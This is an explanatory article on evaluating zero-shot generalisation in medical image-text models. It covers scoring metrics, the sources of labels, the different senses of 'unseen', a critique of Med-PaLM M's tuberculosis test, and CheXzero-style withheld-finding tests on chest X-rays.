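# Zero-shot generalisation of medical multimodal models to unseen clinical tasks and concepts

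## Medical multimodal models and how zero-shot tests are scored

A medical multimodal model is a machine-learning model trained or fine-tuned on biomedical data that takes both medical images and text. The images may be X-rays, CT or MRI scans, microscope slides or skin photographs. The text may be a radiologist's report, a question or a list of possible diagnoses. Developers often report that such a model can recognise a disease or carry out a task without labelled training examples of it. Researchers call a test of this ability zero-shot.

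Interest in zero-shot ability comes from a limit of older image classifiers, which have a fixed list of outputs. A network trained on fourteen chest findings cannot report a fifteenth until someone collects labelled images and trains it again. (A finding is anything that a reader may report on an image, such as a nodule, a fracture or a disease.) *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025), an account of a public competition in chest X-ray classification, cites an estimate that radiology has more than 4,500 distinct findings. The competition's dataset has labels for 45. The total depends on what is counted. The Radiology Gamuts Ontology, the catalogue behind the estimate, holds 16,912 concepts according to *Biomedical Ontologies to Guide AI Development in Radiology*, but these include disorders and surgical procedures as well as things visible on an image. By any count, most findings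 are too rare for anyone to collect thousands of labelled examples, and a new disease starts with none, as COVID-19 did. *Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, identifies emerging infections and rare conditions as the cases where zero-shot recognition matters most.

Medical multimodal models commonly use one of two designs. A contrastive model scores how well a sentence fits an image, while a generative model answers a question about the image in words.

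### Contrastive models

A contrastive model has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Both lists have the same length, so one can measure how closely they point in the same direction, usually with cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1.

The training data are images with the reports that radiologists wrote about them. For an image embedding $v$ and the embedding $l$ of its own report, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, give a common form of the training loss:

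$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(S(v,l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(S(v,l')/\tau)}$$

Here $S$ is the cosine similarity, and the sum is over all the reports the image is compared with, including its own. The fraction is its own report's share of that total, so the loss falls as the image becomes more similar to its own report relative to the others. The temperature $\tau$ is positive, and a small value magnifies small differences in similarity.

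The wording of the reports takes the place of manual labels, so nobody has to mark any image as showing a collapsed lung. However, Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images…* that a model cannot be expected to recognise a finding that the reports never mention, and that it may fail on one they describe under another name.

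Tiu and colleagues' model, CheXzero, set the pattern for classification without labels that many later models follow. For each finding the tester writes a positive and a negative sentence, or prompt, such as "atelectasis" and "no atelectasis" (atelectasis is the partial collapse of a lung). The text encoder embeds both, the image encoder embeds the image, and the two similarities $s^+$ and $s^-$ go through a softmax, a function that turns scores into shares adding up to 1:

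$$P(\text{finding present}) = \frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau)+\exp(s^-/\tau)} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s^+-s^-)/\tau)}$$

In an example with invented numbers, an X-ray has a similarity of 0.31 to "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) and 0.27 to "no pleural effusion". Dividing the difference of 0.04 by $\tau = 0.01$ gives 4, so the probability of pleural effusion is $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 0.98. The same X-ray has a similarity of 0.22 to "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) and 0.25 to "no cardiomegaly", so the probability of cardiomegaly is about 0.05. Each finding is calculated separately because one image can show several at once, and a softmax across all the findings would make their probabilities sum to 1.

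These "probabilities" depend partly on the temperature setting, so the order of the images is more informative than the values themselves. *Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Predictive Embedding Alignment* (2026) uses the same rule with no temperature, which amounts to $\tau = 1$. The effusion in the example would then get 0.51 instead of 0.98, and no image could score below 0.12 or above 0.88. The order of the images for any one finding would stay the same, because a larger difference between the two similarities always gives a larger probability.

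Zero-shot scores can depend heavily on how the prompts are worded. Khlaut, Corbière and colleagues (2026), in *Jolia*, compared CT models on eight pairs of prompt templates and found gaps of up to 24 AUROC points between a model's best and worst template (AUROC is a ranking score, defined below). The choice of template also changed which model scored best. Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, tried seven templates on their model CT-CLIP and kept the one with the best classification scores, "{Abnormality} is present" against "{Abnormality} is not present". Choosing a template this way requires labelled images, even though the training does not. It can also favour a model trained on one particular phrasing, as Khlaut and colleagues observed. They address this by averaging the similarities over many positive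 and many negative wordings. They also tried replacing the positive and negative prompts with the average embedding of 50 reports from patients with the finding and that of 50 reports from patients without it. This brings the text closer to the model's training data, but it requires 100 reports already sorted by finding.

Some tests use only positive sentences. Fytas and colleagues score each image by its highest similarity to any of several positive phrasings, such as "persistent atelectasis" and "mild subsegmental atelectasis". This score is good enough for ranking images, but it is not a probability.

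### Generative models

Developers of a generative model start with a general-purpose large language model, called the base model. They attach a vision encoder, which converts an image into a series of vectors that the language model can process alongside words. They then fine-tune the combined model on thousands or millions of examples, each with an image, an instruction and the desired answer.

Developers differ in how much of the base model they change. For CT-CHAT, a chat model for chest CT, Hamamci and colleagues put a small connecting network between the vision encoder of CT-CLIP and a language model. They first trained only this connector, on writing reports. They then trained it along with a modest set of weights added to the language model, using 2.7 million question-and-answer pairs that another language model had generated from their collection of CT scans and reports. Tu, Azizi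 and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI*, made Med-PaLM M by updating every parameter of Google's general-purpose PaLM-E on a mixture of 14 biomedical tasks, weighted roughly by dataset size.

Since the model outputs text, a classification task has to be phrased as a question. For photographs of skin lesions, Tu and colleagues gave the model the patient's history and six diagnoses lettered A to F, and asked which was the most likely. A test for a single disease can be a yes-or-no question, which is what they used for tuberculosis. Most of their prompts also include a text-only example, a question and answer with a placeholder for the image, to show the model how to format its reply.

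A contrastive model gives every image a graded score. A generative model may answer only "yes" or "no", which lets the tester count right and wrong answers but not rank the images by how likely the disease is. To rank them, the tester needs something more, such as the probability the model assigned to "yes".

### Where the labels come from

Even a zero-shot test needs labels to check the answers against. A radiologist can look at each image and mark what is there, or software can extract the findings from the report that a radiologist wrote during the patient's care. Extraction is far cheaper, and most large collections rely on it. Four collections of chest X-rays recur throughout this field:

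- MIMIC-CXR: 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations at one American academic hospital, with the full reports and labels that software extracted from them.
- CheXpert: 224,316 images of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, with extracted labels for 14 categories and a separate test set of 500 images that radiologists labelled.
- PadChest: about 160,000 images from a Spanish hospital, with labels for 174 findings; radiologists supplied 27% of the labels and a neural network trained on the reports supplied the rest.
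- NIH ChestX-ray14: about 112,000 images from the US National Institutes of Health, with extracted labels but no published reports.

The choice of dataset for a benchmark can depend as much on access as on quality. The CXR-LT competition relied on MIMIC-CXR in 2024, and its organisers moved to PadChest and NIH images for the next edition partly because of new restrictions on earlier datasets, according to *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026).

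Labels extracted from reports contain errors. Lin and colleagues checked them against 406 hand-annotated reports. Averaged over 26 findings, 71% of the positive labels from the competition's rule-based software were correct, compared with 79% of those from the language model GPT-4o. For pneumonia, the figures were 19% and 44%.

Even with flawless software, a deeper problem would remain, because reports and images do not contain the same information. Fytas and colleagues had two radiologists label 650 chest X-rays without seeing the reports, and label the reports without seeing the X-rays. A senior colleague settled disagreements about the images. Across 12 findings, 59% of the positives from the images (469 of 794) were negative according to the reports, and 40% of the positives from the reports (245 of 618) were negative according to the images. Neither set is necessarily wrong. A radiologist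 who writes a report knows why the patient came in and can use that to choose between pneumonia and fluid from heart failure, for example, while a reader with only the image has to guess or stay vague. Readers of images alone also often disagree with each other. The two radiologists' agreement on atelectasis was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they labelled reports, their agreement on the four most common findings was between 0.80 and 0.94.

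The choice of labels affects the scores. For consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces of the lung), the models that Fytas and colleagues tested had an average AUROC of 0.77 against labels from images and 0.71 against labels from reports. For atelectasis, the rankings of the fine-tuned image-text models under the two sets of labels were almost unrelated. A model that leads by a few points on a benchmark with one kind of label may therefore have no lead on a benchmark with the other.

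### Measures and their chance levels

Most measures require a threshold, such as 0.5, above which an image's score counts as positive. AUROC and average precision need no threshold because they depend only on how the scores rank the images. In the table below, $p$ is the share of test images that actually have the finding.

| Measure | Definition | What guessing achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 50% for a coin toss on yes-or-no questions, 1 in 6 with six options; always answering "no" scores $1-p$ |
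| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of images with the finding that the model flags | The share of images flagged |
| Specificity | Share of images without the finding that the model leaves unflagged | The share of images left unflagged |
| Precision | Share of flagged images that have the finding | $p$ |
| F1 | $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity} / (\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity})$ | At most $2p/(1+p)$, from flagging everything |
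| AUROC | Probability that a random positive image scores above a random negative one | 0.5 |
| Average precision | Precision at the rank of each true positive, averaged over the positives | About $p$ |

Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to misread. If 5% of patients have a disease, a program that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. An AUROC below 0.5 means that images with a finding tend to score lower than images without it. Fytas and colleagues saw this in several zero-shot models on atelectasis and consolidation.

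The chance level of average precision, which is the score expected from ranking images at random, is close to the share of images that are positive. If 50 of 1,000 images show a finding, the first 100 images in a random order will contain about 5 of the positives, and the first 200 about 10. Precision is close to 0.05 at any cutoff, so its average is too. Luck at the top of the list raises the average slightly, or by a lot in very short lists. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this score over all the findings in a test, and its chance level is the average share of positives.

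An average precision score therefore means little unless the reader knows how common the finding is. In the 2024 competition, the winning system for findings with training labels averaged 0.567 on findings present in more than 10% of the training images and 0.136 on those present in fewer than 1%. The second score is more than 13 times chance, despite being much lower than the first, if these findings are about as common in the test images.

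AUROC does not change with prevalence in this way, and researchers disagree about whether that is an advantage. Fytas and colleagues prefer AUROC because it lets them compare sets of labels with different shares of positives. Lin and colleagues chose mAP for their competition because they considered that AUROC can look inflated when positives are scarce. For example, a hypothetical model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.9 or more, reads 10,000 images, of which 100 show a rare disease. It flags 90 of those 100, along with 990 images without the disease, so only one flag in twelve is correct. If half of the images showed the disease, nine flags in ten would be correct, with the same AUROC. AUROC is therefore more convenient for testing whether a model has picked up any signal about an unfamiliar finding, while precision is a better guide to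 what a clinic would experience.

A model can also rank images well and still have a very low F1. In an invented example, two of ten images show the finding, and the model scores them 0.46 and 0.38. It scores one image without the finding 0.41 and the other seven 0.30 or less. Of the 16 possible pairs of a positive and a negative image, 15 are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.94. The average precision is the mean of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83. But at a threshold of 0.5 the model flags nothing, so its sensitivity and F1 are both zero. At a threshold of 0.35 it flags three images, two correctly, and its F1 is 0.8.

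A model can rank images well and still have a low F1 if the threshold doesn't suit its probabilities. On the hand-annotated test set of the 2024 competition, a team from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute had the best mean AUROC, 0.836, but came ninth on F1 with 0.265 because the organisers fixed the threshold at 0.5. A team from Yale with almost the same AUROC, 0.833, had an F1 of 0.499. For calcification of the aorta, the Rensselaer system had an average precision of 0.566 but missed every case. The same can happen with zero-shot contrastive scores. If the "no" sentence for a finding lies slightly closer to every image than the positive sentence does, all the probabilities fall below 0.5, however good the ranking.

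The solution is to choose a threshold for each finding, which requires labelled images. Tiu and colleagues used CheXpert's labelled validation images both to choose these thresholds and to select the ten saved versions of the model whose outputs they averaged. Labels therefore influenced the final system, even though its training on the reports used none.

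## What "unseen" means, and the tuberculosis test of Med-PaLM M

The term "zero-shot" does not specify what the training data contained besides labelled examples, and researchers use "unseen" for at least six different situations. A model can succeed in one and have no ability in another, so a claim of zero-shot generalisation means little unless the reader knows which situation it refers to.

### Six senses of "unseen"

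In the mildest sense of "unseen", the dataset is new but the finding is known. Developers might train a model on pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital and test it on pneumonia in X-rays from another, with different scanners, patients and report writers. Success would show that the model does not depend on peculiarities of the first hospital, but it would show nothing about unfamiliar diseases. *BiomedGPT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is a borderline case. It describes its model's results on VQA-RAD, a collection of questions about radiology images, as zero-shot because the collection was absent from training. The best version of the model answered 54.7% of the questions correctly. However, Zhang and colleagues had tuned this version on the training questions of two similar collections, one of which also covers radiology, so the kind of question was familiar even though the images were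 new.

Developers withhold a label when they leave a finding's labels out of training, although images that show the finding and reports that mention it may remain. Success would show that a model can connect a name to an appearance without labelled examples, using the wording of reports or the meaning of the name. CheXzero had no labels for any finding, because its developers trained it only on images and reports. Such a result is less impressive the more of the missing information the remaining data contain. In the 2024 chest X-ray competition, one task covered five findings for which the organisers had supplied no training labels. Lin and colleagues describe how the winning team searched the radiology reports for examples of these findings and trained on them. This turned a zero-shot problem into a few-shot one, in which the model learns from a small number of labelled examples.

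A concept absent from all training text and images is a much harder case. Success would show that a model can work out what a disease looks like from a description in the prompt or from general principles. This is very difficult to test with a model built on a large language model, because the training text covers so much. PaLM, the language model inside Med-PaLM M, was trained on 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, Wikipedia, books, news articles and other sources. Practically every named disease will appear in that corpus. Only a disease that emerged after the developers collected it would be safely absent. COVID-19 would have qualified in early 2020, but its pneumonia can look like other viral pneumonias, so a model might have flagged it without being able to recognise a new disease.

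It is also unclear when a concept counts as absent from the training data. BiomedGPT's training data include unlabelled images of benign and malignant skin lesions, used only to train the model to fill in missing patches, and abstracts of medical papers without images. If these had been its only sources on melanoma, the data would have contained both the word and pictures of the disease, but nothing connecting them. Melanoma would then count as unseen only if a seen concept must have images paired with text.

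In a new combination, the model has seen each part in training but never the parts together. For example, a model trained on CT scans of the lung and MRI scans of the liver might be tested on CT scans of the liver. Success would show that it had learned "CT" and "liver" separately enough to combine them. Tu and colleagues expect this kind of generalisation from Med-PaLM M because all of its tasks are expressed in language. Whether something counts as a new combination or a new finding can depend on vocabulary. Suppose a model has learned to recognise pneumothorax (air in the space around the lung) and pleural effusion (fluid in that space), but the term hydropneumothorax (both together) never appears in its training data. Hydropneumothorax would be a new finding if judged by its name, although the image shows a combination of two findings the model has already learned.

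In a new task or output, the images and findings stay the same, but the model has to do something different with them. Success would show that the model's knowledge is not tied to one format. For instance, Tu and colleagues trained Med-PaLM M on single chest images, then had it write reports from two views. They also trained a version of the 84-billion-parameter model without the chest X-ray classification task, so it had to learn from writing reports instead. This version still classified five conditions with a mean AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.78 for the full model. It is debatable whether this counts as a new task, because a report already states whether the heart is enlarged, and a model that can write one mostly needs to shorten its answer.

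Finally, the imaging type can be new, as when a model trained on X-rays has to interpret ultrasound. Success would show that the model had learned something about anatomy or disease that does not depend on how a particular machine produces images. To test whether BiomedGPT could handle an imaging type missing from its training, Zhang and colleagues trained a version on chest X-rays alone. They then fine-tuned it on labelled images of the new types before testing it, so the experiment measures how much earlier training helps later training, a weaker ability than zero-shot recognition. Even with twice as many passes through the new data, its accuracy was 15.2% lower on questions about CT scans and 8.1% lower on skin images than that of the version trained on all imaging types.

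### The tuberculosis test

The best-known test involves several of these senses at once. In 2023 Tu and colleagues reported "zero-shot generalization to novel medical concepts and tasks" in Med-PaLM M. Their evidence for generalisation to a novel concept was a test on tuberculosis, a bacterial infection that usually affects the lungs.

Med-PaLM M comes in three sizes, with 12, 84 and 562 billion parameters. The smallest combines an 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM with a 4-billion-parameter vision encoder. The other two use larger versions of PaLM and the same 22-billion-parameter vision encoder. The 14 training tasks come from 12 public datasets with over a million examples in total. The data include medical exam questions, mammograms, skin photographs and DNA sequencing data converted into images. For chest X-rays, the model learned to write reports and classify abnormalities, both from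 the MIMIC-CXR dataset.

The test set contains 138 frontal chest X-rays from Montgomery County in the United States, of which 80 are normal and 58 show signs of tuberculosis. The originals measure 4,020 by 4,892 pixels, according to Zhang and colleagues, while Med-PaLM M takes images of 224 by 224. Each X-ray therefore had to be shrunk about 22-fold in both directions, which removes a lot of fine detail.

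Tu and colleagues asked the model for a yes-or-no answer on whether tuberculosis was present. As in most of their prompts, they put a text-only exemplar before the question. They argue that the method counts as zero-shot because the exemplar had no image and they wrote it by hand instead of taking it from the training data. This is reasonable, since an exemplar without an image cannot show the model what tuberculosis looks like. However, it could bias the model towards "yes" or "no", which would affect the balance between missed cases and false alarms.

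The table below gives the accuracies that Tu and colleagues reported. The other columns are calculated from them. The intervals are 95% Wilson confidence intervals, and the last two columns show the lowest that sensitivity and specificity could each be, given the number of errors.

| System | Accuracy | Correct, of 138 | 95% interval | Lowest possible sensitivity | Lowest possible specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
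| Med-PaLM M, 12 billion | 86.96% | 120 | 80–92% | 69% | 78% |
| Med-PaLM M, 84 billion | 82.60% | 114 | 75–88% | 59% | 70% |
| Med-PaLM M, 562 billion | 87.68% | 121 | 81–92% | 71% | 79% |
| Always answering "normal" | 58.0% | 80 | – | 0% | 100% |

All three sizes of Med-PaLM M did much better than always answering "normal" would have, so the model's replies clearly carried information about the images. The test is too small to rank the sizes, because the best got only seven more X-rays right than the worst and their intervals overlap widely.

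Tu and colleagues compare Med-PaLM M with an ensemble of specialist models developed for these X-rays, which had an accuracy of 92.60%. That is about 128 correct answers, slightly above the top of the interval for the largest Med-PaLM M. They call Med-PaLM M competitive, which seems fair for a model that had no training images from Montgomery. But the two accuracies were probably measured differently. The ensemble's training set is listed as 138 images, which is the whole collection, so its score presumably comes from cross-validation, in which each image is used for training in some rounds and for testing in another.

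Tu and colleagues report only accuracy for this test, not sensitivity or specificity, so the reader can't tell how many of the errors were missed cases and how many were false alarms. The largest model made 17 errors. If all of them were missed cases, it found 71% of the tuberculosis cases and raised no false alarms. If all of them were false alarms, it found every case but also flagged 21% of the healthy people. If a clinic screened a population in which one person in 100 has tuberculosis, every positive result would be right in the first scenario, and about 95% would be wrong in the second.

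Models that give yes-or-no answers often err mostly in one direction. *Performance of vision language models for optic disc swelling identification* tested models including LLaVA-Med, a medical multimodal model, on photographs of the back of the eye. With one prompt, LLaVA-Med had an accuracy of 79.8% but a sensitivity of 2.2%, and only 228 of its 1,074 replies were valid answers. With another prompt, every reply was valid, and it had a sensitivity of 77.0%, a specificity of 21.6% and an accuracy of 36.8%. *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, which covers brain, chest and eye images, reports that MedGemma classified most images as normal, while Llama 3.2 classified most as diseased. Med-PaLM M's accuracy of 88% on a fairly balanced test rules out a bias that extreme, but the model could still lean strongly towards one answer.

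An AUROC, which needs no threshold, would have avoided the problem. Tu and colleagues say they left it out because they set up the test as question answering, and AUROC requires a probability for each possible answer. This is a little puzzling, because they phrased all their classification tasks as multiple-choice questions and still report AUROCs for the chest X-rays, skin photographs and mammograms.

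### Does the result show a new concept?

The step from these accuracies to a novel concept depends on four premises:

1. Med-PaLM M had not learned about tuberculosis in training.
2. The prompt contained no labelled example of it.
3. The answers were right far more often than a fixed answer would be.
4. A model can get these answers right only by recognising tuberculosis.

Judging by the accuracies, the model almost certainly did better than it would have by always giving the same answer, and the text-only exemplar is a minor concern. The more serious concerns are what the model had learned before the test and what the test required it to do.

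Tuberculosis was probably mentioned in the training text. Med-PaLM M learned to write reports from MIMIC-CXR, and the organisers of the 2024 competition later extracted a tuberculosis label from that collection's reports. This is not quite proof, because Tu and colleagues trained the model to describe the findings on an image, and radiologists often name a suspected disease only in a report's conclusion. However, the training prompts also included the reason for each examination, which tends to mention any suspected disease.

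Other sources are even harder to exclude. One of the training tasks consists of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and India has more tuberculosis than any other country. PaLM was also trained on Wikipedia. A model could have learned from such text that tuberculosis often produces cavities in the upper lungs. It could have learned from MIMIC-CXR what such a cavity looks like, even if no report in the collection mentioned tuberculosis.

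Tu and colleagues acknowledge the training on MIMIC-CXR, and add that the model was "not trained to explicitly predict the TB disease label". They also present their results on new concepts and tasks as "preliminary evidence". The objection about earlier exposure does not apply to the narrower claim that the model answered a question about a disease for which it had no training labels, on X-rays from a new source. In the terms used above, that is a missing label and a new dataset, whereas the paper's phrase "unseen medical concept" suggests something much stronger. Even if they intended only the narrower claim, it would still be interesting, because for rare conditions a hospital would want a model that can handle diseases without training labels.

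The narrower claim has a second problem. Every X-ray in the Montgomery collection is either normal or shows tuberculosis, so a model that outputs "yes" whenever it detects any abnormality will do as well on this test as one that recognises tuberculosis. Med-PaLM M had plenty of training in detecting abnormalities, which is the purpose of both its main chest X-ray tasks. The accuracies could therefore reflect a familiar skill applied to X-rays from a new place, which is the mildest of the six senses of "unseen".

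Any connection the model made between the word "tuberculosis" in the question and the image could be very loose. A model that treats "tuberculosis" as a word for anything wrong with the lungs would give the same answers. The results also do not include PaLM-E, the base model, so they cannot show how much of the ability came from medical training.

Results on MIMIC-CXR suggest how much harder it is to detect tuberculosis when other diseases are present. The four best systems in the main task of the 2024 competition had the extracted tuberculosis labels to train on, but Lin and colleagues report that the systems' average precision for tuberculosis was only between 0.060 and 0.073. These scores are low partly because tuberculosis is rare in that collection and the extracted labels contain errors. Still, unlike Med-PaLM M, those systems had to pick out tuberculosis from among patients with pneumonia,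 tumours, scarring and heart failure.

### The written explanations

Tu and colleagues also prompted Med-PaLM M to explain its answers and had a radiologist review the explanations for one of the Montgomery X-rays. Such explanations could in principle show that the model noticed more than a general abnormality. Tu and colleagues describe the result as an emergent ability to reason about medical images.

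The instructions in this prompt state that the questions concern tuberculosis versus normal X-rays, and tell the model to work step by step. The question is only whether the X-ray is normal. The text-only exemplar before it has the same question, with the answer "no" and a remark about fluid along the wall of the left chest. The prompt does not require the model to distinguish tuberculosis from another disease.

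The 84-billion-parameter model identified the X-ray as abnormal. It described a cavity in the upper lobe of the right lung, with thickening of the membrane around the lung, and reported that the left lung appeared clear. The radiologist agreed about the right-lung cavity and considered it the most important finding. However, the left lung also had a small cavity in its upper lobe. The model also omitted a large dense area low in the right chest, probably consolidation of the middle lobe.

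The 562-billion-parameter model found the same cavity and correctly noted that there was no fluid around the lungs. It also described scarring in the right middle lobe and enlarged lymph nodes on the right side and in the centre of the chest. The radiologist gave partial credit for these because they might refer to the dense area. This model also missed the small cavity on the left, but it did not declare the left lung clear. The 12-billion-parameter model did not describe the image coherently.

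The two larger models found the main lesion and located it correctly, but neither answer mentions tuberculosis. A cavity in an upper lobe is typical of tuberculosis, but lung cancer, fungal infections and abscesses can also cause cavities, and a radiologist would describe any of these in much the same words. The example therefore shows that the models recognised a familiar finding. Because it is only one X-ray, it cannot show how often their descriptions are right.

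The smallest model could not describe this X-ray coherently, but it answered 120 of the 138 yes-or-no questions correctly, only one fewer than the largest. The 84-billion-parameter model could describe the image but had the lowest accuracy of the three. The yes-or-no test therefore does not seem to require the ability to put the findings into words. Tu and colleagues suggest that the explanations depend on the size of the language model. They may be right, but the vision encoder also grew from 4 to 22 billion parameters between the smallest model and the 84-billion-parameter one, which could explain the difference instead.

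### The same test with a much smaller model

Zhang and colleagues repeated the tuberculosis test on BiomedGPT with the prompts and settings used for Med-PaLM M. The version they tested has 182 million parameters, about one three-thousandth as many as the largest Med-PaLM M. For a fair comparison, they added the MIMIC-CXR training images and reports to its training data and fine-tuned it on the 14 tasks that Tu and colleagues used. They plot the result in a figure and describe it as competitive with Med-PaLM M.

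This result is easy to confuse with another BiomedGPT result on the same collection, which was supervised rather than zero-shot. After fine-tuning on labelled Montgomery X-rays, the three sizes of BiomedGPT had accuracies of 75.9%, 82.8% and 89.7%. These figures would fit 22, 24 and 26 correct answers on a test set of just 29 images. If the test set was that small, each X-ray changes the accuracy by more than three percentage points.

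BiomedGPT's zero-shot result confirms that Tu and colleagues' finding was not specific to one model, but it gives less support to their interpretation. BiomedGPT was trained on the same reports as Med-PaLM M, as well as medical abstracts, so it had any exposure to the word "tuberculosis" that those reports gave Med-PaLM M. And if a much smaller model can perform about as well as one with 562 billion parameters, the test probably does not require much medical knowledge. This is consistent with the similar results across Med-PaLM M's three sizes, and with the possibility that detecting any abnormality is enough to do well.

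### Telling tuberculosis from other disease

A conclusive test would need three groups of patients from the same clinics, so that the model could not use differences between scanners to tell the groups apart. The first group would have tuberculosis confirmed by sputum culture. The second would have other lung conditions that can look similar, such as bacterial pneumonia, lung cancer and old scars. The third would be healthy. The tester would ask the model about tuberculosis in every case, then calculate sensitivity, specificity and AUROC separately for tuberculosis against healthy lungs and for tuberculosis against the other conditions.

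Suppose there are 100 patients in each group, and a model that only detects abnormalities answers "yes" for 90 of the patients with tuberculosis, 90 of those with other diseases and 10 of the healthy ones. Its accuracy is 90% on tuberculosis against healthy lungs, slightly better than Med-PaLM M's, but 50% on tuberculosis against other diseases, which is chance. If an otherwise identical model answers "yes" for only 20 of the patients with other diseases, its accuracy on the second comparison is 85%. Testing on the Montgomery collection would not distinguish these two models, because it has no patients with other diseases.

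A simpler check needs no new images: the tester asks the same question about the Montgomery X-rays but replaces tuberculosis with another condition. A broken rib would be an easy substitute and lung cancer a harder one. If the model answers "yes" to the same X-rays whatever the condition, the name has no influence on its answers. Failing this check would show that the model cannot recognise tuberculosis, though passing would not prove that it can. Neither check addresses whether the model learned about tuberculosis from its training text. To test this, developers would have to train a second model without any text that mentions the disease.

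Researchers in Uganda have collected images with roughly the right structure. For *PaliGemma-CXR*, Musinguzi, Murindanyi and Katumba (2025) gathered chest X-rays from people with suspected tuberculosis at urban and rural hospitals. They point out that most earlier tuberculosis research relies on a few collections, such as Montgomery, that do not represent the places where the disease is most common. Radiologists sorted the images as tuberculosis, normal or "sick but no TB". Two radiologists read each image, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. That left 784 X-rays with active or inactive tuberculosis and 332 normal ones, but only 33 in the third class.

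Musinguzi and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma, a general-purpose model from Google, on these images and several related tasks. It reached an accuracy of 90.3%, but its recall (sensitivity) averaged over the three classes was only 60.8%. These figures fit a model that does well on tuberculosis and normal lungs but recognises almost none of the patients with other illnesses. The researchers set aside about a tenth of the images for testing, so the test set probably included only about three such patients, too few for a firm conclusion. The score is also not a zero-shot result, because the model was fine-tuned on labelled examples of all three classes.

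They also tested PaliGemma without fine-tuning, which is a zero-shot test, but of a base model rather than a medical one. Its accuracy was 67.7%, and its recall and precision, averaged across the classes, were 33.3% and 22.6%. A model would get these figures by giving the same answer for every image. Since about 68% of the X-rays in the collection show tuberculosis, that answer was almost certainly "tuberculosis".

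## Findings withheld from training on chest X-rays

The Montgomery X-rays cannot show whether a model tells one disease from another, but larger chest X-ray collections have labels for dozens of findings. Testers can hide some of these labels from a model and check whether it can still tell those findings from everything else. The design has four steps:

1. The testers choose the findings to withhold, for example scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine) and bulla (a large air pocket in the lung).
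2. They delete the labels for these findings from the training data.
3. They train the model on what remains, which may be labels for other findings, radiologists' reports or both.
4. They give the model the names or descriptions of the withheld findings and score only its answers about those.

If images of a withheld finding such as scoliosis stay in the training set, the model can learn what a curved spine looks like without learning its name. Researchers call this design transductive, and they call it inductive if the images are removed too. The reports matter even more. If the training reports often pair the word "scoliosis" with an image of it, removing the label withholds very little. One way to avoid this is to choose a disease that the reports do not cover. *How Does Diverse Interpretability of Textual Prompts Impact Medical Vision-Language Zero-Shot Tasks?* (2024) uses COVID-19 as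 the only unseen disease in its test of models trained on MIMIC-CXR.

### Competition between seen and unseen findings

In *Multi-Label Generalized Zero Shot Learning for the Classification of Disease*, Hayat, Lashen and Shamout (2021) randomly split the 14 findings in the NIH collection into ten for training and four to withhold: oedema (fluid in the lung), pneumonia, emphysema (damaged, over-inflated lung tissue) and fibrosis (scarring). They removed every X-ray with any of these four labels from the training set, rather than removing only the labels.

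The network was trained without reports, so its only link to the withheld findings was their names. BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, turned each name into an embedding, and the network learned to place every X-ray close to the names of its findings. For the test, Hayat and colleagues added the names of the four withheld findings. One term in their training loss kept the similarities between names close to their values in BioBERT, so that a new name would be near those of related findings. On the validation images, this term raised the AUROC for withheld findings from 0.60 to 0.66 and had almost no effect on the AUROC for the others.

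On the test images, the mean AUROC was 0.79 for the ten trained findings and 0.66 for the four withheld ones, which ranged from 0.60 for fibrosis to 0.74 for emphysema. The test set has 10,510 images, less than half of the 20% the researchers say they set aside, probably because they left out X-rays with none of the 14 findings. If so, 0.66 measures how well the network distinguished the withheld findings from other abnormalities, which is harder than distinguishing them from healthy lungs.

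Scoring only the withheld findings gives the model a hint that no clinic could give, namely that the answer is one of those few. In a stricter variant, generalised zero-shot learning, trained and withheld findings compete for the answer. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), a comparison of general image classifiers, found that accuracy on unseen classes dropped significantly once the training classes were also possible answers. Its summary score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on seen classes, $a$, and on unseen classes, $b$:

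$$H = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A classifier with 90% accuracy on seen classes and 10% on unseen ones has an ordinary mean of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%.

Hayat and colleagues report a harmonic mean of 0.72, but they calculate it from AUROCs, which mostly leave out how findings rank against each other. AUROC compares images on one finding at a time. If the network scored "pneumonia" too low by the same large amount on every image, its AUROC for pneumonia would not change, but pneumonia would never appear among a patient's most likely findings. The network's lists of most likely findings are more informative. Its top three included 47% of the findings present, and 28% of the entries were correct. However, these figures cover all 14 findings together, so they don't show how often the top three included a withheld finding.

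### CheXzero

Tiu and colleagues trained CheXzero (2022) without labels, but they withheld none of the text accompanying the X-rays. They started from CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose model for matching photographs with captions, and trained it on the X-rays of MIMIC-CXR, each paired with the "impression", the part of the report that summarises the radiologist's conclusions.

On the 500 test images of CheXpert, CheXzero had a mean AUROC of 0.889 over five findings, ranging from 0.816 for atelectasis to 0.932 for pleural effusion. The best model trained on CheXpert's labels had a mean AUROC of 0.931. CheXzero's mean F1 of 0.606 was not statistically significantly different from the average of 0.619 for three radiologists. This comparison with radiologists is the basis for the phrase "expert-level" in the paper's title.

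The five findings are a favourable choice because they are common and radiologists mention them often. Tiu and colleagues ran a broader test on 39,053 PadChest images labelled by radiologists, covering 57 findings with more than 50 cases each. The AUROC was at least 0.9 for six findings, at least 0.7 for 38 (including those six), and below 0.7 for the remaining third.

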